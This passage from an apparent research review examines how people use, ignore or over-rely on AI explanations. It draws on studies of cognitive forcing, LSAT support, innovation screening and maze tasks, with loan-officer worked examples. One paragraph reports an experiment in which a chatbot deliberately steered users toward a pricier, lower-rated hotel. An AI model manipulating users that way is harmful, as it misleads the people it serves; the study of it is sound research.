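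*Sensible reasoning in two tasks* reports that later studies generally agreed with Wason that most people fail to consider other hypotheses and try to confirm their favourite by listing examples of it. Researchers called this confirmation bias. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that much of this behaviour is better understood as a *positive test strategy*, in which people test cases that they expect to have the property in question. People can do this without wanting to be proved right.

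Suppose a loan officer can type imaginary applicants into the bank's system and see whether it would approve them. She believes that approval depends on income, but it actually depends on credit history. For simplicity, assume that under each belief, an applicant has a 0.9 chance of approval if he does well on the relevant factor and a 0.1 chance if he does badly. Assume also that she initially considers the two beliefs equally likely.

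Bayes' rule gives the effect of each answer:

odds after the answer = odds before × (probability of the answer if history decides ÷ probability of the answer if income decides)

| Imaginary applicant | Chance of approval if income decides | Chance of approval if history decides | Odds for history over income after an approval | Odds after a rejection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High income, good history | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
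| Low income, good history | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| High income, bad history | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 to 9 | 9 to 1 |
| Low income, bad history | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

If the officer tries 20 rich applicants with good histories, the system will approve nearly all of them, and the odds will still be 1 to 1. She may well feel that she has 20 pieces of evidence for her belief about income. She would have learned more from a single poor applicant with a good history, because if the system approves him, the odds move to 9 to 1 that it goes by history.

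A rich applicant with a bad history would work just as well. Asking about him is also a positive test, since her belief predicts that the system will approve him. The first 20 queries were useless because both beliefs predicted the same answer, which need not be true of a positive test. Klayman and Ha similarly note that "seeking disconfirmation" can mean examining cases that you predict will lack the property or examining the cases most likely to prove you wrong. The rich applicant with a bad history is disconfirming only in the second sense.

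Real applications won't correct her mistake, because people with high incomes often have good credit histories too. Most of the files she sees will be of the two kinds that can't help her tell the beliefs apart. She could use the system for years and become much more confident while remaining just as mistaken.

An officer who is already confident needs more than one good query. If she begins 95% sure that income decides, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of income over history. One approval of a poor applicant with a good history changes the odds to 19 to 9, so she should still lean towards income. A second such approval, if it counts as independent evidence, changes them to 19 to 81, so she should then be 81% sure that history decides.

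All of this assumes that she has thought of credit history as a possibility. If she hasn't, she has no particular reason to vary it. An explanation could then do more than a series of queries, because an accurate feature attribution would put credit history at the top of the list and give her the rival belief she was missing. The section "Does it help to question the system in conversation?" covers whether people use a chat box to ask for this kind of information.

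The spacecraft students may have faced a similar problem. Reichenbach and colleagues note that students could tell similar faults apart only by how certain readings related to each other. If a student opened one reading, saw that it fit the aid's diagnosis and stopped there, that reading might have fit a different fault equally well.

### When positive testing is sound

Positive testing is often a good way to find out that one is wrong. Suppose the officer expects the system to rate a particular 100 of 1,000 applicants as high risk. The system does rate 100 as high risk, but only 60 of them are applicants she expected. She is therefore wrong about 80 applicants: 40 she expected to be rated high risk who weren't, and 40 others who were.

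She has a 40% chance (40 in 100) of finding a mismatch if she checks someone her belief picks out, and about a 4% chance (40 in 900) if she checks someone it doesn't. The first check, the positive test, is nine times as likely to prove her wrong.

Suppose her belief and the system each pick out a share p of applicants, and let e be the share that her belief picks out but the system does not. Because the two pick out equal shares, e is also the share that the system picks out but her belief does not. A positive test finds a mismatch with probability e/p, and a negative test with probability e/(1 − p), so the positive test is more likely to find one whenever p is below one half.

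For something common, the advantage is reversed. Suppose the system approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, and the officer also expects it to approve 800, but only 700 applicants are in both groups. Checking an applicant she expects to be approved reveals a mismatch 12.5% of the time (100 in 800), compared with 50% (100 in 200) for one she expects to be rejected. So if a bank approves most applicants, an officer who wants to understand its *approvals* should check applicants she expects the system to reject.

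The right test also depends on whether the belief is too narrow or too broad. In Wason's experiment the guess was narrower than the rule, so every set that fit the guess also fit the rule, and positive tests could never expose the mistake. If the guess is too broad, only positive tests can. For example, the officer may think that the system rates every self-employed applicant as high risk, when it does so only for those self-employed for less than two years. She will discover this if she tries a self-employed applicant with ten years in business, but not if she tries salaried employees.

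The same reasoning applies to checking the system's output. A loan officer who re-examines only the files rated "high risk" can find applicants the system wrongly rated that way, but she will never find a risky loan that it rated safe. Bahner and colleagues' students faced this problem when their aid failed to raise an alarm. Half of them had seen the aid miss two faults during training, and only 18% of that group overlooked the first fault it missed in the test. Among the other half, who had only heard that failures might occur, 80% overlooked it. During quiet periods, the group that had seen failures opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with about 14 for the others.

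### Whether expertise or disagreement improves the search

Expertise changes what people ask for more reliably than how much they ask. Dhaliwal's experts and novices opened about the same proportion of explanations, but of different types. Knowing the subject also helps people notice that an output is odd, as the physicians did. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, found that both novices and experts monitor automation too little and follow its mistakes. It also found that people become complacent when they have several tasks to handle at once, which is the case in most jobs that involve supervising an automated system.

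Experience with AI may mainly make people more sceptical. In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants with AI experience abandoned a correct answer for a wrong suggestion 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for those without it. But they were also slightly less likely to accept a correct suggestion when they had been wrong (47.1% against 51.0%). With bar charts, the experienced participants switched more often when the AI was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%). The researchers did not test these subgroup differences statistically, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight, but there is little sign in them that experienced users read explanations more perceptively.

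People spend more time on a decision when the AI disagrees with them, and they open more explanations when the disagreement is moderate. It's less clear that the extra effort improves their decisions. In *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence*, Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues describe an experiment set in an online rental market. People were less likely to follow a recommendation that looked like an anomalous loss than one that looked like a gain, and seeking an explanation had only a limited effect on whether they followed the recommendation. Spillner and colleagues also found that the longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it when the AI disagreed, which protects them from the AI's mistakes but also makes them less likely to correct their own.

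Users may look for more information when they share the work with the system. *Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* reports a field experiment in which 41 users of a financial planning system used more explanations when they had to solve the problem jointly with it. People who have to contribute to the answer have a practical reason to understand how the system is reaching it, though using more explanations doesn't necessarily mean using them better.

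Users' checking improves most clearly after they have seen the system make a mistake. Reichenbach and colleagues gave half of their 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Among the students who had the longest session, those who had seen this early mistake later opened 97.4% of the relevant readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. When the system gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen an earlier one accepted it (4.5%), compared with 9 of the other 44 (20.4%).

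A difference of five percentage points in checking seems too small to explain a fourfold difference in errors. Perhaps the students who had seen a mistake also paid more attention to the readings they opened. Their trust in the aid recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking did not decline. All the students, including the nine, had been warned to cross-check every diagnosis.

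The benefit of seeing an aid fail may not carry over to other kinds of error. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, students who had seen the aid miss faults watched the system more closely when the aid reported no fault, but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students did. In an earlier experiment by the same group, students who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they didn't watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault.

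## Do people decide better when they choose what to see or when they are shown it?

There is no good evidence that either arrangement leads to better decisions in general. The experiment that comes closest to a direct test found no difference in overall accuracy, but participants who could choose had to press a button to see the recommendation as well as the explanation. Indirect evidence is mixed. Displayed explanations sometimes help people catch errors and sometimes just make them more likely to follow the system's advice, while experiments on learning suggest that choosing helps people who already know roughly what to look for.

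### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing officers who press "Why?" with officers who don't can greatly overstate how much explanations help, since careful officers may press it more often. Suppose a bank has 40 careful loan officers, who catch 60% of wrong ratings, and 60 hurried ones, who catch 20%. Suppose also that reading the explanations has no effect on what officers catch. If 30 of the careful officers and 10 of the hurried ones use the button, the users will catch 50% of wrong ratings and the non-users about 27%. A bank that compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the explanations nearly doubled the share of wrong ratings caught.

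Carnegie Mellon University's *AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* describes an experiment in which most participants (61%) said they had asked an AI for direct answers to a test's questions. Their solve rate dropped, while those who asked only for hints or clarifications stayed level with the control group. The article attributes the harm to total reliance on AI. But the participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been better at the problems, or keener to solve them, from the start.

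A fair test randomly assigns people either to get a button that opens the explanation or to have the explanation already on the screen, and then compares everyone in each group, including those who never press the button. The explanation must be the same in both groups. If the button opens a credit record and the display is a written rationale, the test partly compares records with rationales. Both groups must also see the recommendation from the start.

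Such a test would show which interface is better but not why. An officer who chooses what to see gets different information from one who sees a standard set, and she may also pay more attention to it because she asked for it. A *yoked design* separates these two effects. One person chooses what to see, and a partner sees exactly the same items without choosing. Any difference between them comes from the act of choosing, since their information is identical. With a third group that sees a standard set picked by the designer, the whole difference can be broken down:

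choice − preset = (choice − yoked) + (yoked − preset)

Suppose the choosers catch 45% of wrong ratings, their yoked partners 35%, and the people with the standard display 50%. Choosing then raises the catch rate by 10 percentage points, but the choosers pick worse information than the designer did, which lowers it by 15. A researcher who tested only the first two groups would conclude that officers should choose for themselves, even though they would do better with the standard display.

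The yoked partner is a poor stand-in for a user of preset disclosure because she sees items that another person picked to answer their own questions. A competent designer should be able to choose more useful items for her.

### The closest thing to a direct test

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied interface features, including a button, that make users think before accepting a recommendation. This approach, called *cognitive forcing*, comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

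The analysis included 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrates, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each choice came from a list of about ten, so someone who guessed would remove the right ingredient about 10% of the time.

A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested four replacements for the one highest in carbohydrates. It explained each suggestion by giving the replacement's estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. The researchers set the AI to be right 75% of the time. In the other cases, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing one that had few. For example, its list might leave out the rice on a plate. A participant could catch the mistake by comparing the list with the picture.

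Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

- *On demand*: the participant saw the suggestion and explanation only after clicking "See AI's suggestion".
- *Update*: the participant decided alone, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change the decision.
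- *Wait*: the suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

Each participant worked through two blocks of questions with a different, randomly assigned design in each. The main results pool the three forcing designs:

| | No AI | Displayed at once | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removed the right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
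| Removed the ingredient the AI suggested, AI wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, all cases | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion and explanation removed the right ingredient 8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. People without the AI got the same questions right 49% of the time. Forcing closed a little less than half of that gap.

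But forcing didn't improve accuracy across all cases. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the immediate display and 67% with forcing. So forcing seems to have made people reject some good suggestions along with the bad ones. If people behaved the same way with a better or worse AI, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 80% of the time. Because the averages are rounded, the true break-even point could be several percentage points higher or lower.

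It would be tempting to take this as evidence for explanations on request, but there are two problems.

The on-demand design hid the recommendation itself. In the bank, this would mean that the officer couldn't see "high risk" until she clicked. Someone who never clicked was in the same position as the people with no AI, who did far better when the AI was wrong. If half of the on-demand participants never clicked, and the other half behaved like the people with the immediate display, the group would have removed the right ingredient about 28% of the time when the AI was wrong. That is close to the pooled 27%, and it could happen without anyone reading an explanation more carefully. An ordinary "Why?" button doesn't protect the officer in this way, because she has already seen the rating.

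The other problem is that the 27% is an average over three quite different designs, in which people decided before seeing the advice, waited for it or clicked for it. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, but their study was small enough that it could easily have missed a moderate one. The 663 decisions they analysed for cases of wrong advice come to about 44 people per design, with three such cases each.

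The experiment therefore shows that immediately displaying a recommendation *and* its explanation can make decisions much worse when the recommendation is wrong. It didn't test what happens when everyone sees the recommendation and only the explanation is behind the button.

### Who benefits from being made to think

Buçinca and colleagues also measured *need for cognition*, the degree to which a person enjoys effortful thinking. They asked participants four questions about it and split them into two halves by score. Overall, the upper half got both choices right 44% of the time, compared with 23% for the lower half.

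When the AI was wrong, the upper half got both choices right 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it. The lower half went from 3% to 6%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already have an advantage and warn that it could widen the gap.

That conclusion looks shaky. When people chose which ingredient to remove, forcing helped both halves by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% in the upper half and from 9% to 26% in the lower half). The researchers also analysed each half separately, and finding a significant effect in only one half doesn't show that the effects differ.

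Surprisingly, when the AI suggested removing the wrong ingredient under the immediate display, the half of participants who enjoy thinking more removed it 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the other half. Enjoying thinking evidently did not make them check the suggestion. The gap may be partly because the other half made more mistakes of their own (38% of these cases, compared with 16%), which left fewer cases in which they could copy the AI's mistake. With forcing, the rate for those who enjoy thinking more fell to 57%.

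Need for cognition also affects how researchers should study "Why?" buttons. According to Buçinca and colleagues, earlier research consistently found that people who score high on it look for more information and process it more deeply. These people would probably press the button more often, and they also did better at this task. If researchers compared people who opened the explanation with people who didn't, they would therefore mistake a difference in ability for an effect of the explanation.

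Users' preferences would be a poor basis for choosing an interface. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted the system more were less accurate, as were those who said they would like to use it often. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate display.

Adding a forcing step doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot steered people towards a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price. Half of the control group chose it. Among people who received a notice about the manipulation as it was happening, only 13% did. Another group received the same notice with a forcing step, and their choices did not differ significantly from those of the control group *or* from those of the group with the plain notice. So the experiment doesn't show that the extra step spoiled the notice, but it gives designers no reason to add one.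 (Notices and explanations timed by the system come under "Should explanations be shown by default or offered on request?".)

### Why the effect of reading decides the question

People almost certainly read more explanations when they are shown them automatically than when they have to ask for them. Whether showing them automatically is better depends on how reading them affects people's decisions.

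Let r be the share of wrong recommendations for which users read the explanation when they have to ask for it, and s the share when it is displayed. Let d be the change in the rate of overreliance that reading causes. If reading has the same effect on everyone, then:

overreliance with display − overreliance with button = (s − r) × d

Suppose people who read no explanation follow 50% of wrong recommendations, and that people read 60% of displayed explanations but open only 5% of those behind a button. If reading an explanation lowers this overreliance by 20 points, it will be 38% with display and 49% with the button. If the explanation is persuasive and reading it instead raises overreliance by 10 points, the figures will be 56% with display and 50.5% with the button. The button is better in the second case because fewer people read the explanation.

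Reading an explanation probably doesn't affect everyone equally. People who open one may do so because they have a specific doubt, and they may read it more critically than people who are shown it automatically. That would favour providing explanations on request. But if request rates are as low as those in browser and search logs, a designer mostly needs to know how displayed explanations affect ordinary readers, and the experiments disagree about that.

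### When displayed explanations help

The strongest recent result in favour of display comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with different kinds of support from an AI:

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Answered correctly when it was wrong |
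| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people accept more of the right answers and recover from more of the wrong ones, so the explanations didn't simply make them more trusting or more suspicious.

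The three percentages in each row are consistent only if the AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its predictions therefore did worse than if they had copied every one, while people who read the language model's explanations did 12.5 points better than the AI alone. Outperforming the AI is rare in the studies described here, and Buçinca and colleagues' participants did worse than their AI in every condition. Still, the LSAT participants with the best explanations answered wrongly on more than half of the questions the AI got wrong.

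The type of test probably helped. An LSAT question includes all the information needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of an explanation against the text. For example, they can check a claim that the passage rules out answer B by rereading the passage.

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) asked 300 people to make 50 predictions each from real data. Half predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and the other half predicted whether people had high or low incomes. Participants saw no AI prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with a rule explaining it, which listed a few facts about the person that were enough to determine the AI's answer.

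When predicting income, people were more accurate if they saw the AI's predictions, which were right about 84% of the time. Adding the rule made no significant difference. When predicting reoffending, people weren't significantly helped by either the prediction or the rule. The AI was right only about 69% of the time, and people without it were right 63.7% of the time, so its predictions could add little. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the explanations, but not a large one.

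A rule of this kind contains no information about whether the prediction is right. If it includes a young man's age and four earlier offences, it will look the same whether or not he goes on to reoffend. People could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent, and the explanations didn't significantly affect how well they did.

Displayed reasoning may also fail to protect people who know the subject from an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about teaching, some with suggestions from an AI. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions were wrong significantly more often than people who saw none, whether they saw a bare label, written reasoning or highlighted text. With the label alone, tutors answered wrongly in 66% of these cases and the online participants in 75.5%. With written reasoning and no highlighting,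 the two groups did not differ significantly. The reasoning may have persuaded the tutors and removed their advantage, though a non-significant difference is weak evidence for that.

### The study of 228 evaluators

In August and September 2026, several articles reported that AI systems that explain themselves can lead to worse decisions. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) and Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* both describe an experiment with 228 evaluators of innovation proposals. The experiment dates from 2024 or earlier, since Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* summarises a 2024 working paper on it. The researchers have since revised that paper and presented a version at a conference.

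*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the design. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs contests for social ventures, on its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 volunteers from the wider community) decided whether each of 48 real submissions was good enough for the next round. Some criteria were objective, meaning evaluators could check them against facts, and others were a matter of judgment.

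OpenAI's language model GPT-4 recommended whether each submission should pass or fail, and named any criteria it failed. Evaluators worked alone, with the recommendation, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of these three conditions. They stress that the rationale was a plausible justification generated by the same process as the recommendation, not a description of how GPT-4 had arrived at it.

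Evaluators who had AI help, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission than those who had none. Adding a rationale did not change how often they followed the AI on objective criteria, but it made them follow the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria. Experts and volunteers responded in the same way.

More compliance would be good if the recommendations were better than people's own judgment. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports on the quality of 3,002 screening decisions. Evaluators with AI help made better decisions than evaluators without it, but those who saw rationales did no better than those who saw only the recommendation. Rationales increased compliance most when they were persuasive or consistent across criteria.

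The 2026 revision seems to report a worse result for explanations. Wright quotes it as finding that recommendations alone improve decision quality and that "narrative explanations do not". The two versions therefore appear to differ on whether people given rationales decided better than people working alone. In both, the rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions more than the recommendation alone did.

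According to Wright, the harm came from wrong recommendations to reject. Evaluators who read a rationale for rejection turned down more submissions that an expert panel thought should advance. Okoone adds that they also advanced fewer submissions that the panel would have rejected. Organizers of a contest for unusual ideas may not think it worth losing good submissions to screen out more weak ones, but a bank might accept a similar tradeoff if a bad loan costs it much more than a lost customer.

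Okoone also reports that evaluators who saw the AI's verdict agreed with it about 75% of the time, compared with 54% for those who had not seen it. The difference of about 21 points is a better measure of the AI's influence than the 75% agreement rate.

Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks. When the AI recommended failing a submission on objective criteria, evaluators who clicked more on its recommendations overrode it more often, especially if they had a rationale. Perhaps looking more closely helped them find mistakes. But evaluators chose how much to click, so those who clicked more may have already disagreed and been looking for grounds to object.

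The study is limited by its measure of quality, which is agreement with a panel of four experts. The experts may misjudge unconventional ideas, and nobody yet knows which submissions will succeed. Evaluators also had no way to request rationales. If the rationales mainly persuaded people, evaluators who had to ask for them would have read fewer and been misled less often, but this is an inference from the formula above.

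Explanations can also make people too ready to reject advice. In a 2022 working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management, DeStefano and colleagues describe "overconfident troubleshooting", in which decision makers who can see how an algorithm works reject its recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand a complex process. A loan officer might see that the system gives little weight to an applicant's new job, decide this is a mistake, and override a correct rating. Researchers who measured only overreliance would count this override as a success.

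Displayed explanations seem to work best when readers can check them against something else on the screen. This would explain the difference between the LSAT questions and the innovation proposals, since no passage of text can establish that a health venture deserves a place in the next round. But Buçinca and colleagues' participants could have checked the AI's list against the picture and mostly didn't, so readers apparently also need a reason to check.

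### What learning experiments say about choice

Psychologists have done more careful research on the effect of choice in learning than in decision support. In an experiment that Doug Markant and Todd Gureckis published in 2014, people learned to sort simple shapes into two categories. The shapes varied in size and in the angle of a line. One group designed the shapes they wanted to learn about and then found out the category of each. Each of them had a "yoked" partner, who saw the same shapes in the same order without choosing them.

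People who chose what to see learned the category better than their partners when it depended on only one of the two features, but not when it depended on a combination of both. Being more awake and interested probably doesn't explain the advantage, because that should have helped with both kinds of category.

Markant and Gureckis argue that people pick examples that test their current idea. Those examples may be of little use to a partner with a different idea. Suppose a loan officer wonders whether the bank's system gives more weight to debt or to credit history. She asks about imaginary applicants who differ in debt and credit history but have the same age and income. Her yoked partner suspects that the system uses age. He sees all the same answers, but he can't use them to test his idea because the applicants are all the same age.

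This also explains why the advantage can disappear. People usually start with simple ideas, such as "large shapes belong in the first category". They soon find the correct rule by testing if it is also simple, but they ask the wrong questions if it depends on a combination they haven't considered. Many automated systems combine dozens of inputs, so most loan officers are closer to the second situation.

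The classroom research is less favourable to choice. In 2004, David Klahr and Milena Nigam reported an experiment with 112 third and fourth graders who were learning to run a fair test by changing one thing at a time. The children rolled balls down ramps that differed in steepness, surface and length. One group designed their own experiments without guidance. The other watched a teacher set up good and bad experiments and heard why each one was or wasn't informative. Among children who did not already know the method, 77% of those with a teacher mastered it, compared with 23% of those without guidance.

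The children who mastered the method later judged science-fair posters equally well, whether or not they had discovered it for themselves. Far fewer children mastered it by discovery.

The children with a teacher also received an explanation that the others never got, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of choice. However, the added explanation makes it quite a good parallel for preset disclosure. The children who explored alone could see how far each ball rolled, but nobody told them that they could not find out why by changing three things at once. The officer who asked about 20 rich applicants with good credit histories was in the same position.

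In 2011, Louis Alfieri and colleagues combined the results of 164 studies of discovery learning. In 580 comparisons, people who received explicit instruction did better than people left to discover things on their own, by 0.38 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average person with instruction ahead of about 65% of those without it. In another 360 comparisons, people who explored with help, such as feedback, worked examples and prompts to explain their thinking, did better than people taught in other ways, by 0.30 standard deviations on average.

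The research on learning suggests that leaving people to choose without support is usually worse than instruction, but that supported choice can be better than either. It therefore doesn't show that people should simply be told things. An ordinary "Why?" button offers hardly any support, because it doesn't suggest which question to ask or alert the officer that she has missed something.

These results may not carry over directly to decision aids. A pupil learns a method to use later, so the time she spends on wrong approaches may eventually help her, whereas a loan officer has to decide about the applicant in front of her. Learners in experiments also usually find out whether they were right, while a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and will never learn whether the applicants she turned down would have. This lack of feedback probably makes unsupported choice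 even less effective in a bank than in a classroom.

### When choosing should win

Choosing what to see helps an officer when she can ask about something the designer did not anticipate, such as the guarantor missing from the standard display. It also helps when she has two specific explanations in mind for a surprising rating and can request the item that would distinguish between them.

A user who chooses what to see is at a disadvantage if she has no suspicion to begin with, or if her suspicion leads her to items that would look the same whether she was right or wrong, as sometimes happens with positive testing. A long menu also makes it harder to choose well if she doesn't know what the items mean.

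Whether an officer does better by choosing what to see depends heavily on how often her hunches are right. Suppose the system can make ten kinds of error, each of which shows up in only one of ten items, and the standard display contains the three items that expose 60% of wrong ratings. An officer who reads that display carefully can catch 60% of them. An officer who uses a button to open only one item has to pick the right one for more than 60% of all wrong ratings to do better, including those that look normal. If she opens an item for only 30% of wrong ratings, she can catch at most 30%, even if she always picks the right item.

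The display's advantage depends just as much on careful reading. If the first officer reads it properly for only a quarter of the wrong ratings, she will catch about 15% of them, and the second officer could easily do better by asking only when she has good reason to. A designer could also show the three most useful items and put the other seven behind a button, so that an officer could still ask about the guarantor.

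### How much direct evidence there is for preset disclosure

There is almost no direct evidence that preset disclosure leads to better decisions than explanations on request. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this, but it doesn't settle the question.

In Mao's comparison of links with ordinary text, described under "Do people look for the information that would reveal an error?", people made better decisions with the links. But the study compared two ways of getting at explanations, and no group had every explanation already on the screen. The spacecraft experiments also had no group that saw all the readings at once. The studies from 2025 and 2026 described in this section either displayed an explanation or left it out, so they can show whether a particular explanation helps the people who see it, but not whether those people would have done better by asking for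 one.

The case for preset disclosure therefore rests on indirect evidence that people rarely ask for explanations, often fail to notice errors that match their own beliefs, and tend to learn less when left to explore unaided. The last two findings suggest that users will often fail to find what they need. The first could count for or against preset disclosure, because people who rarely ask miss misleading explanations as well as useful ones.

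A fairly simple experiment could settle the question. Researchers would show everyone the recommendation and randomly assign each person to see an explanation on the screen, have the same explanation available behind a button, or have none. Some recommendations would be wrong, and in half of those cases the explanation would expose the error. The main obstacle is recruiting enough people. With one wrong recommendation per person, researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40%. Showing each person several wrong recommendations would reduce that number but might teach participants to distrust the system, in which case the experiment would no longer represent an officer whose system is usually right.

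## Why do people leave explanations unopened?

People leave explanations unopened because reading one often isn't worth the time, because it may tell them something they would rather not know, and because they misjudge how useful it would be. Experiments support all three reasons. The first probably accounts for most unopened explanations, although the evidence for it is indirect because the main experiments on effort put the explanation on the screen instead of behind a button.

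### When reading isn't worth it

The rule given under "How often do people ask for an explanation when they can?" compared the cost of opening an explanation with the errors it would help the user catch. It left out the harm an explanation can do by making the user doubt a correct output. For a user who would otherwise follow the system, the net value of reading is:

(1 − p)dL − pfL − c

Here p is the system's accuracy, so the chance of a wrong output, which the earlier rule called p, is 1 − p. The explanation exposes a share d of the system's errors, but it also leads the user to reject a share f of the right outputs. L is the loss from a wrong decision, and c is the time and effort of reading. So (1 − p)dL is the gain from catching errors, and pfL is the loss from rejecting right outputs.

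The formula assumes a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With four possible ratings, an officer could replace a wrong rating with another wrong one, so the gain would be smaller.

Suppose the explanation exposes half of the system's errors (d = 0.5) and leads the officer to reject 1% of its correct ratings (f = 0.01). A wrong decision counts as a loss of 10 units, and reading the explanation as a loss of 0.3.

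| System's accuracy | Gain from errors caught | Loss from good advice rejected | Cost of reading | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.30 | +0.11 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| 98% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.35 |

In this example, reading the explanations stops being worthwhile once the system is right about 92% of the time, so an officer who never opens them is behaving sensibly if the system is right 98% of the time.

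At 98% accuracy, reading the explanation would gain her almost nothing even if it took no time. Reading time aside, an explanation does more harm than good when p/(1 − p) is greater than d/f. In the example d/f is 50, so reading is harmful once the system gives more than 50 right ratings for every wrong one.

Higher stakes favour reading an explanation only if it is good enough at separating wrong outputs from right ones, because L, the loss from a wrong decision, multiplies the harm of reading as well as the gain. With a system that is 90% accurate, reading is worthwhile once L exceeds about 7 units. At 98% accuracy, L has to exceed 1,500 units, and at 99% no loss is large enough to make reading worthwhile.

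However, if a rating looks so odd that the officer thinks it has only a 70% chance of being right, the net value of reading its explanation rises to 1.13 units. She could reasonably skip most explanations and open only those for odd ratings. As with Gregor and Benbasat's anomalies, this policy fails when the system's error matches her own belief.

### Changing the effort and the reward

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh effort against benefits in roughly this way. They argue that overreliance is often a strategic choice. A user can follow the AI without effort, or put in the work to check its answer or find her own. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

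In five studies, 731 people recruited online had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was the AI's path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would see the mistake.

In one study, 340 people solved mazes with an AI's suggestion, shown either alone or with the path highlighted on the maze. Highlighting the path made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes (10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares), but on large mazes (50 × 50) it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. This makes sense because people can solve a small maze quickly without help, while following a coloured line through a large one is far easier than searching for the exit.

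Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the explanation harder to use by writing the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"). People followed wrong suggestions more often with the list than with the highlighting, and the list was no better than no explanation. It gave the same information as the highlighting, but to check it, people had to match a long string of words to the squares of the maze.

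Another version made mistakes easier to spot by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. That is a small group, and designers can rarely do the same, because a system that could mark its own mistakes could usually avoid them. But the result shows that overreliance isn't inevitable when an error is obvious.

In a study of 114 people solving large mazes, participants also followed fewer wrong suggestions in the half of the session that paid 50 cents for each correct answer than in the half that paid 1 cent.

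Nobody in these studies had to ask for an explanation. The last study came closest, by having 76 people choose between the AI's suggestion alone for 100 credits and the suggestion with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find how much each person would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for highlighting on a medium maze than on a small one, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions. On a medium maze, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so people valued highlighting, the easier format, about 2 cents more than written directions.

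People probably made these bids more to save effort than to make better decisions. They valued highlighting more on medium mazes than on small ones, although the earlier study found no clear reduction in overreliance at either size. A user may therefore open an explanation because it makes the work easier, whether or not it helps her catch errors.

The maze results fit the formula fairly well. Highlighting lowers c, the blue line raises d, and the larger bonus raises L. The maze results may also explain why participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment followed so much bad advice about food. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that checking an AI's list of ingredients takes about as much effort as judging the picture unaided, so the explanation saved people little effort.

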